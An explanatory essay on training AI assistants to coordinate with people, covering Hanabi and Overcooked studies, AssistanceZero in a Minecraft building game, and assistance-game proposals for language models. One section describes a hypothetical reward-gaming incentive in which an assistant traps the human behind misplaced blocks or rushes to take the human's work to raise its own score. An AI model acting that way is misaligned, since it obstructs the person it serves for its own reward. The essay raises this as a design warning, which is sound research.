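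Conventions can also give actions private meanings. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints about colour and number to help each other play cards in the right order. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

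### Why competition hides the problem

Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, although the programs had never trained with people. Carroll and colleagues explain why the same method can fail in cooperation with two small games, in which the AI moves first and the human second:

| | Competitive game | Cooperative game |
|---|---|---|
| AI's payoff if the human plays as expected | 3 | 8 |
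| AI's payoff if the human makes a mistake | 7 | 1 |

A human's mistake helps the AI in the competitive game, because the AI has planned for the most damaging reply, but leaves both of them worse off in the cooperative game, where the AI has planned for the most helpful one.

Game theory supports this for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium policy earns at least its equilibrium payoff, on average, against any opponent. Equilibrium policies from separate training runs also form an equilibrium when paired, because each is a best response to any equilibrium policy of the other side. Neither is true of the dinner game, where two policies can each do perfectly with the right partner and still earn 0 together.

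### The first Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested their explanation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens that were awkward to share. In one, Coordination Ring, the cooks had to travel round a loop.

They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the games into two halves. They built a human model from each half by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to predict what a person does in each situation. One model served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues later used human models to train an assistant for building in Minecraft.

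Agents trained by self-play scored far lower with the simulated human than with themselves. They struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better. A group of three agents that had trained together did no better than the self-play agents, probably because training together also let them develop shared habits.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where its human model was poor. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Coordination Ring, for example, those agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

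The evidence from people was also less conclusive. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many of them because the participant was testing or obstructing the AI instead of cooking. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### Training with varied partners and in varied kitchens

Human models need recordings of people, which are expensive to collect. In 2021 Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. It has two stages:

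1. Train several pairs of agents separately by self-play, and save copies from early, middle and late in training.
2. Freeze all these copies and train a new agent to work with partners drawn from them at random.

The separate runs supply different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled people. Suppose half the partners in the dinner game always chop and half always wash. An agent that always does the same job earns 5 on average, but one that watches briefly and then takes the job its partner isn't doing earns nearly 10. Training therefore rewards the agent for paying attention to its partner.

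The method works only if the saved partners are different enough. Kang and colleagues developed state blocking to produce more varied partners. It picks a situation in the game, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and penalises a partner for getting near it. If the spot is in the bottom corridor of a kitchen, the partner learns to take the top corridor. The main agent trains half the time with partners like this and half the time with copies of itself, without being told what is blocked. As training goes on, state blocking becomes less likely to block anything essential, such as picking up a plate, because the main agent learns little from a partner that can't cook.

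The table shows average scores in four of the Overcooked kitchens, with AI partners only:

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, other runs | Fictitious Co-Play, other runs | State blocking, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |

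Each method's agents played with partners trained by the same method, so more skilful partners may explain some of the difference. But state blocking also did best on average with partners trained by other methods. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking's settings separately for each kitchen, which is another reason for caution.

All these agents trained in the kitchen where they were tested. In 2025, Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent by self-play in a large number of computer-generated kitchens. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is useless if the next kitchen has its pots elsewhere, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work.

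Training in varied kitchens doesn't remove every private convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained only on varied layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the layouts. They trained a population of partners across generated layouts, then trained a new agent with those partners, again across generated layouts. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, this agent scored about twice as much as the agent trained on varied layouts alone. It also beat that agent in 100 new Overcooked kitchens, where methods trained in a single kitchen failed.

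The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later. It could do this well only by anticipating its partner, and it came to represent how skilled the partner was. In one situation it held an onion while one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it usually used the nearer pot and relied on the partner to bring the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot to make sure one soup got started.

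### Ruling out arbitrary conventions

Another approach is to prevent the agent from learning arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues introduced other-play for this purpose in 2020. It uses the symmetries of a task, which are swaps that leave the task unchanged.

Suppose two cooks have to open the same cupboard at the same moment. Four identical blue cupboards are worth 10 points each, and a green one is worth 9. An agent trained by self-play will probably settle on one particular blue cupboard and earn 10 with its training partner. But two separately trained agents that both prefer blue will pick the same cupboard only a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5. Other-play shuffles the blue cupboards independently for each partner during training, so choosing blue averages 2.5 there too. Both agents therefore learn to open the green cupboard and earn 9 with each other. The green cupboard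 works like a focal point, except that the agents find it by calculation.

Other-play works only if the designer knows the symmetries, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these can be unknown or hard to identify. Other-play also can't choose between two good conventions that are not symmetric to each other.

Off-belief learning (Hu and colleagues, 2021) controls what agents infer from past actions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that shows why this helps. The first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off at no loss of points, give up 5 points to show the animal directly, or end the game and receive 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and the second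 player can decline to guess and receive 0.5.

A pair that has agreed on what the light means earns 10. Two strangers who each make up a code are right half the time and average 0. At the first level of off-belief learning, the second player learns as if all earlier actions had been random. If the first player uses the light, the second therefore gets no information from it and declines to guess, and the pair earns 0.5. The first player does better by showing the animal, which earns 10 − 5 = 5. This is the best that strangers can do if nothing favours one code over the other.

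Later levels reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. A level-2 agent interprets actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. In Hanabi, a level-1 agent has a reason to give hints about playable cards, because that information is immediately useful. A level-2 agent can therefore learn that a hinted card is probably playable. Separate training runs tend to reach similar conventions because they all start from literal meaning. However, the method needs a simulator that can replay imagined histories, and training several levels takes a lot of computation.

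In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents and 26.2 for online human players of all skill levels.

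The people differed from the agents mostly in using a kind of hint where a hint about one card means that the partner should play a different one. Agents at no level had learned to use it much. The people used more conventions but scored lower, averaging 18.5 points out of 25 compared with 24.2 for the level-5 agents. Even so, an agent that doesn't know this hint convention will misread such a hint from a person who does.

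### Coding agents and conventions in words

In November 2026 Chirra and colleagues reported that general-purpose language models had overtaken the specialised methods on two coordination benchmarks. They gave each model the rules of a game, ordinary programming tools and up to two hours. The model had to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, but could test it only with copies of the program or with partners it wrote itself. The finished program played without further help from the model.

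One benchmark was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which players see only part of the kitchen and wrong dishes lose points. These are averages over six kitchens, again with AI partners only:

| Method | With its own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
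| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs by different models also worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Weaker models scored lower, so the ability to coordinate seems to grow with general capability. But it also depends on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that would score as high as possible with copies of themselves, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. These models were better at whichever task they were given, including inventing private conventions.

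The models may coordinate partly because they have read many of the same things. Memorised solutions probably don't explain this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the models also did well in two kitchens designed for the study. Shared ideas about what is natural could still help, but whether they also help the models coordinate with people depends on how much people share those ideas.

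Hanabi gives some evidence on that question, because Chirra and colleagues could use two kinds of bot based on human play. One kind had learned from recorded human games. The other, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows conventions that a community of players teaches to beginners. The maximum score is 25:

| Player | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
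| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions in words | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Agents trained by self-play with extra randomness almost always work well with agents from other runs of the same method, but they do badly with both kinds of bot. The runs all learn compatible ways of playing, but these differ from how people play. High cross-play scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with a person.

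Giving Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of the conventions raised its score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores when paired with itself. Its score with the other bots fell slightly, so a description helps most when the partner follows the same rules. The last row shows a network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the description. This network combined the skill of self-play with conventions that people use.

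Hayler and colleagues show that capable models can fail to coordinate. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that a light usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 called "dog" the natural reading. Both could have avoided the risk by choosing to show the animal. They consistently did so, and earned 5, when the researchers gave them a shared set of general principles for coordination. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol chose this safe option far less often than GPT-5.2. Much of the difference between these results and those of the coding agents may be because the agents could write, test and revise, while the models in this test answered directly.

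### Tests with people

Chirra and colleagues did not test with people, and they warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. Two other 2026 projects did test with people, both in Overcooked.

Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games in five kitchens with agents trained by seven methods, without telling them which method had trained each agent. Agents trained with state blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivered soup, and the highest ratings from people for smooth coordination. All of these advantages were statistically significant.

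Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where they played one game with each of six agents. The agent trained with varied partners and kitchens scored significantly higher than the other five, even though it had never seen the kitchen being tested and four of the others had trained in it. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Its internal estimate of each person's skill loosely matched the experience that person reported.

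Neither project tested the other's methods, so it isn't clear whose methods work better with people. The games were also very short, so people had little time to change their own habits.

### When both sides adapt

Training with varied partners doesn't guarantee that an assistant will adapt. In the dinner game, laying the table earns 6 with every partner, so an assistant that can't tell partners apart may learn to lay the table and ignore its partner. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and a second one. Training partners are usually fixed, but real people adjust to the assistant while it adjusts to them.

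If the assistant treats the human as fixed, both may keep changing their plans and never settle on one, like the two cooks who swapped jobs every evening. Conversely, an assistant trained only with partners who stick to their plans learns to wait and follow, so neither starts if the person is also waiting to follow.

Training two adaptive agents together might seem to be the answer, but it brings back private conventions. In a version of Overcooked with three recipes, agents that Biswas and colleagues trained together succeeded 100% of the time with their training partners and 18.75% with others. NestRL avoids this by training one level at a time:

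1. At level 0, designers write simple partners that each stick to one recipe.
2. At level 1, agents learn to work with these fixed partners, and so learn to adapt.
3. At level 2, the assistant learns to work with a varied set of level-1 agents, which adapt to it but no longer learn.

Each level is frozen before the next begins, so two agents can't invent a private code together. The levels also make the agents adapt in order, which is one way around Loftin and Oliehoek's result that no assistant can learn to work with every possible adaptive partner.

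The level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 assistant learned that such partners will follow, and committed first in 79.6% of games. With adaptive AI partners it had not played with before, its success rate was 82%, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with fixed partners. Nested training also improved five existing designs, raising the success rate of one, PACE, from 56% to 83%.

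Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play with NestRL and with PACE. The pairs delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. The rate rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive. PACE kept its original training in this comparison, so the study can't show how much of NestRL's advantage came from nesting rather than from other differences between the designs.

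Taking the lead was a good solution here because all three recipes were equally valuable. In an assistance game, the human may want a particular dish, and an assistant that commits to one first may lead an obliging person to make the wrong one. Biswas and colleagues leave cases with hidden human goals to future work.

### When a good team score hides an idle assistant

People's ability to adapt also makes the results harder to interpret, because a team's score doesn't show how much the assistant contributed. If one person can deliver four soups alone and gets no help, and another can deliver two alone and the assistant delivers two more, both teams score 80 points.

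In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) set out to measure cooperation separately from the score. They counted useful handovers, in which one party's action makes the other's possible and the object ends up in a finished dish. For example, an onion counts if one cook leaves it on the counter and the other puts it in the pot, but not if they pass it back and forth.

One study paired 36 people with agents trained by four methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, in two kitchens. Making soup takes both cooks in Forced Coordination, while either cook can make it alone in Counter Circuit, although passing onions over the counter is faster.

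| | Cooperation required | Cooperation optional |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between team score and useful handovers | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Share of people's offered handovers that the agents ignored | 37–41% | 70–98% |

So the score was a good indicator of cooperation only when the task required it. The second row probably overstates how often the agents ignored an invitation, because the measure counts putting an onion on the counter as an invitation even if the person only wanted to free their hands.

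This affects how much the other studies with people can show. Each recipe in the NestRL study needed an ingredient from each player, so a team with an idle assistant would have delivered nothing. In Counter Circuit, one of the two kitchens in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a high score could come from an assistant that cooks well alone and keeps out of the way. The participants' ratings of the assistant's adaptability are some evidence against that. A more direct check would be to have each person also play alone and subtract that score from the team's.

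In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for useful handovers to the training reward. Handovers increased, but the score stayed about the same. Handovers are not valuable in themselves. In the dinner game, the best arrangement is for one party to chop while the other washes, which requires no handovers.

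## Learning preferences and coordination together

Most agents trained in Overcooked knew which dishes earned points and only had to learn how to work with a partner. In a full assistance game, the assistant also has to learn what the human wants, and each kind of learning makes the other harder.

Suppose the assistant in the sandwich-or-soup game prepares a tomato and dinner fails. If the human wanted a sandwich, the assistant needs a better belief about θ. If the human wanted soup but prepared two tomatoes themselves, the assistant guessed the dish correctly but needs to predict the human's actions better. The reward is 0 in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from it which mistake to correct.

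The helper's timing also matters. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that has to infer which coloured blocks a person is trying to put together. It has little left to do if it works out the goal late, but it can lose a lot if it commits early to the wrong goal and then has to change course.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues studied both kinds of learning in a building game based on Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the blueprint, and the two can't talk, so the assistant has to learn from what the human builds.

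At each step, either party can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The pair gains 1 point for every correct placement or removal and loses 1 for every incorrect one. The blueprints came from houses people had designed in Minecraft, and the tests used houses the assistant hadn't been trained on.

There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can still be useful without knowing the whole blueprint. It can dig out a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs much more information to add the final decorations.

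### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains an agent over many games, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. PPO agents easily learned to build the house when they could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when they couldn't.

A block that is correct with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is negative when p is below 1/2. An untrained assistant puts random blocks in random places, so it is nearly always wrong. Early in training, it therefore learns most clearly that building loses points, while doing nothing scores 0. Once it stops building, it also gets little data on which blocks would have been right.

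The shared reward makes it hard to unlearn this lesson. Suppose the assistant is now right about a certain block 60% of the time, so placing it earns 0.2 on average. PPO has to estimate that gain from the total reward for the rest of the game, which also depends on everything the human goes on to do. If this total typically varies by 10 points from game to game, the assistant needs about 2,500 tries before the typical error in its average falls to 0.2. With only the reward for that one block, 24 tries would be enough.

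The table shows averages over 1,000 test games with a simulated human. It counts only the human's placing and breaking of blocks, not their movements.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
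| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### The danger of rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the noise caused by the human's actions. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained this way is no longer solving the assistance game. It could earn more reward by keeping the human from acting, so that it can do the work itself.

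Suppose a wall needs ten more blocks, and each party would place five. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks earns 5 points. If it traps the human behind two misplaced blocks, it loses 2 points but can then place all ten blocks itself and finish with 8. Under the shared reward, trapping the human lowers the total from 10 to 8, so the assistant has no reason to do it.

The assistant could also gain in less dramatic ways, such as rushing to place blocks the human was about to place. A company would create a similar incentive if it judged a coding assistant by the share of the code the assistant wrote.

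With this reward, the PPO assistant built only 3.5% of the house, and the simulated human took as many actions as when building alone, so there is no evidence that the assistant kept the human from working. A more capable assistant would have more opportunity to exploit the reward.

### Predicting the blueprint and the human separately

AssistanceZero keeps the shared reward but separates predicting from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating moves ahead. To simulate a move, AlphaZero needs the resulting position and a measure of how good it is. An assistant has neither, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the blueprint.

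AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. It uses one neural network with a memory of the game so far and four outputs:

| Output | What it gives | What it learns from in training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of each assistant action | The choices that the search made |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that the pair went on to earn |
| Reward parameters | The probability of each block type at every location | The true blueprint |
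| Human action | The probability of each human action | What the simulated human did next |

The third output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints manageable because the network has to produce only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten possibilities (nine block types or air) at each of 1,100 locations. These probabilities don't capture how blocks depend on each other. If the walls are either all oak or all stone, the output can give each wall block a 50% chance of being oak, but it can't show that they will all match. The network can still learn to revise its prediction for every wall once the human places the first oak block.

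The assistant then plans by tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures. Each simulation goes through these steps:

1. Choose an assistant action, favouring actions that have done well in the search so far, that the policy output rates highly, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the next state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprints.
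4. Repeat from there until the simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search, and use the value output to estimate the reward after that point.
5. Use the total to update the estimated value of every assistant action along the way.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search has tried most often.

Steps 2 and 3 let the assistant account for the division of work. Suppose it gives each of two gaps an 80% chance of needing a plank, and expects the human to fill the left one next. In most simulated futures, going to the left gap duplicates the human's work, so the search favours the right one. An assistant that had the same belief about the blueprint but didn't predict the human's actions would have no reason to prefer either gap.

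To reduce noise while keeping the shared reward, the search also estimates the human's and the assistant's parts of the reward separately and adds them together. For the human's part, it uses the belief about the blueprint after the human's simulated action, because that action is evidence about what the human wants. For the assistant's part, it uses the belief from before that action, because the assistant can't reveal anything about a blueprint it hasn't seen. This keeps the random choice of human action from adding noise to the assistant's part.

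### Choosing the human model

To train an assistant over many thousands of games, the researchers needed a simulated human. They recorded 18 games played by five people, with half the games played alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. They then compared human models that maximised reward, models that imitated the recordings, and models that used piKL, a method that plans ahead by search but stays close to an imitation model.

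| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to what people do. An error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 means about one in 200,000.

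The reward-maximising models built far too quickly and predicted people badly. The imitation model was best at predicting people one step at a time, but its small errors added up over a game, and it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted people almost as well and built at close to human speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best across the full range of simulated humans, while those trained with reward-maximising models did worst. The researchers therefore used piKL to train the assistant for the study with people.

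### Results with simulated and real builders

With the imitation model as its partner, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The simulated human needed 158 block actions instead of 200, and the pair completed more of the house. With the piKL model, the assistant built 26%, and the human's actions fell from 245 to 179.

The researchers also built an assistant roughly the way companies build language models. They first trained it to predict, without access to the blueprint, what a simulated human would do in 10,000 games. They then trained it to imitate the experienced player's recorded help. Paired with the piKL model, the assistant built only 3% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 241.

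Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

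Some of the assistant's behaviour looks like a sensible division of work. It dug out the foundation after watching a person outline it, and finished a roof while the person built another part of the house. But the main results can't separate the benefit of dividing the work well from the benefit of predicting the blueprint well. An assistant that knows more about the house places more correct blocks, which reduces the person's work even if the assistant ignores what the person is about to do.

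Removing only the human-action prediction from the search could separate these causes. The researchers tested two other changes. Without memory, the assistant's contribution fell from 25% of the house to about zero. Without a training term that stopped the blueprint prediction from fitting recent houses too closely, its contribution fell to 18%. Both results show that inferring the blueprint from evidence is important, but they don't isolate the effect of coordination. Another useful test would be to show every assistant the blueprint and count how often each one duplicates the human's work.

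Building houses also tests coordination less severely than the dinner game, where a single clash loses everything. A house has many blocks, and two builders can usually work in different places, so a clash wastes only a step or two.

The imitation-trained assistant learned to help from only nine recorded games, whereas AssistanceZero practised at length with a simulated human. The results favour practice with a good human model over imitating a few examples, but they don't show how well imitation would work with much more data. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, because it is hard to judge a single step, such as moving left, on its own.

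### When the human's policy changes

AssistanceZero learns a best response to a fixed human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which both parties can adapt, and the assistant sees the human's action in each round before it responds.

The researchers measure performance by assistance regret:

α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward the two parties actually earned).

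Here α sets how much of the best possible reward the human and the assistant have to match. Suppose α is 1 and, over 1,000 rounds, the best fixed pair would have earned 900 points, but the human and the assistant earned 700. The regret is 200.

The human privately plans a policy for themselves and one for the assistant, but can carry out only their own. Suppose the best pair of policies would earn 900, the planned pair would earn 850, and the pair actually carried out earns 700. The regret then splits into a planning cost of 900 − 850 = 50, because the human's plan wasn't the best one, and a coordination cost of 850 − 700 = 150, because the assistant didn't follow its part.

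The loss from poor coordination depends on how often the plan changes, because the assistant has to find its new part by trial and error each time. With standard learning methods, the loss over T rounds grows roughly as √(T × S), where S is the number of periods during which the plan stays the same. Over 10,000 rounds, √(T × S) is 100 if the plan never changes, 1,000 if there are 100 periods, and 10,000 if the plan changes every round. The plan may still need to change, because the first one may be bad.

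Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a planning algorithm that keeps the planning cost near √T with only about √T policy changes. Setting S = √T makes the coordination cost √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), which gives their main result. The human should change policy rarely because the coordination cost grows with S. To adapt quickly, the assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action. In the dinner game, it would learn one response to chopping and another to washing.

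### What a shared code gains

The code that replaces this trial and error starts with a random string of human actions, chosen beforehand, that means "new plan". When the plan changes, the human performs this string and then spells out the assistant's new policy with further actions. If each party has four possible actions and they play 10,000 rounds, the string takes 14 rounds and the policy takes 4. The string is long enough that the chance of it appearing by accident during the game is at most 1 in 10,000.

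Each change then takes a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of T, so about √T changes take roughly √T rounds in total, down from T^(3/4).

These formulas give useful guarantees only for very long games. If each partner has four actions and the unstated constants are 1, the full formula with the code allows a loss of more than 10,000 points over 10,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing because a round is worth at most 1 point. The guarantee becomes useful after tens of millions of rounds with the code, and tens of billions without it. Real pairs might do much better, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

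The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the assistant in the Minecraft study couldn't do when it worked with people. In daily life, somebody would have to tell the assistant how well each round went.

### The limit on efficient planning

The 63% in these guarantees is the value of α, which is exactly 1 − 1/e. This limit comes from the difficulty of choosing the best plan, so it would remain even if a single planner controlled both parties.

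Suppose the human can press one of two buttons, and the assistant responds to each with a fixed dish. The human could be in any of six moods. Stew suits moods 1 to 4, curry suits 1, 2 and 5, and pie suits 3, 4 and 6. A planner that starts with the dish that suits the most moods picks stew, and adding either of the other dishes then covers only five moods. Curry and pie together cover all six.

Checking every pair is easy with three dishes, but the number of combinations becomes enormous with many buttons and dishes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with a guarantee better than 1 − 1/e would also solve a version of this problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, and simple methods can do better in particular games. In the example, starting with stew still satisfies five moods out of six.

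The results also assume that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the pair does. If an opponent could choose each new preference after studying the pair's past behaviour, no learning method could guarantee a shrinking average loss. In some games with two human actions and at least three possible preferences, the pair would lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they played. They could avoid this only by randomly switching between codes together, but each party makes its random choices separately. The assumption can also fail without an opponent, since a person may tire of a dish because the assistant keeps making it.

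### Whether a trained assistant reasons as the model assumes

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a good framework, but he doubts they offer a solution if the most capable AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. In his view, such training searches for a program that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program it finds. For the safety argument to hold, that program would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs could pass the same training, and only some would reason this way.

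In the Minecraft game, one assistant might infer from a broken block that the wall is too high, while another might have learned the rule "when the human breaks a block, break the rest of the row". The two would behave identically if people in training broke blocks only to lower walls. If someone then broke a block to make a window, the second assistant would break the rest of the row, while the first could consider whether the person wanted a lower wall or a window.

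AssistanceZero is closer to what Shah would prefer, because he is more optimistic about assistance games for systems that plan or search explicitly. Its designers can compare its predictions about the blueprint with the real one. But the policy output did just as well in tests with the search turned off, building 27% of the house on its own. Nothing in the training forces that output to rely on the blueprint prediction, so an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the assistant acts on it.

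I think the objection is strongest for situations unlike those in training. When people's requests resemble the training tasks, good behaviour in tests is useful evidence regardless of what produces it.

### From building games to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing, but not testing, a way to train language models through assistance games. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who wants the task done, and another would see the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

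This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, which scoring single replies does not. The assistant would also gain less from fooling the simulated person, because the judge would have access to the task. For a coding assistant, the judge could be a set of tests hidden from the simulated person, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the person hadn't noticed.

This doesn't answer Shah's objection, because it still selects a model by its behaviour in training. It also depends on how well a language model can imitate a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence with a very similar method in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They gave a simulated user a hidden goal and let a small language model talk with it for up to five exchanges. Judges who could see the goal then scored the conversation.

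They trained one assistant with a language model told to act as a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance, and the second won 58%. The choice of human model also made a large difference in the Minecraft results.

In automated tests on real users' requests, assistants trained with larger role-playing models did no better, but using a larger model fine-tuned on real messages did help. Compared with role-play, training with the fine-tuned model helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends more on solving the problem than on the interaction. The study with people measured which assistant they preferred, so it doesn't show whether the training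 taught either assistant to keep track of its uncertainty.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studied agents that never received a requirement their users had stated. The trained agents already asked for most of the missing identifiers, and getting them to ask more helped little. They still had difficulty recognising, before they acted, which requirement was unresolved.

Another approach is to write the uncertainty into the program instead of relying on training to produce it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that does this without any training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. The system then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the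 improvement is enough to justify asking. REVOIR makes the same comparison as in the email example, but it has to work out the probabilities itself.

In a test of planning household tasks for simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked. When users could easily fix an answer afterwards, REVOIR often correctly estimated that asking first would gain nothing.

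Developers can inspect REVOIR's list of possible meanings, which partly addresses Shah's concern. But a language model proposes and weights the meanings, and it may leave out the right one. The system also assumes that the user leaves all the physical work to the assistant, so it doesn't have to decide who does what. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave for future work tasks in which both the user and the assistant act.

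*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) comes closer to testing both kinds of learning together. In a pilot study, people worked with a robot that didn't know their goal. They needed 5.2 steps on average when a language model explicitly inferred the goal before planning, 6.4 when it planned without that step, and 10.2 with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The first two results make the more informative comparison because only the goal inference differs. They suggest that explicit inference helps even a planner that already coordinates fairly well, though the pilot is too small to show by how much.
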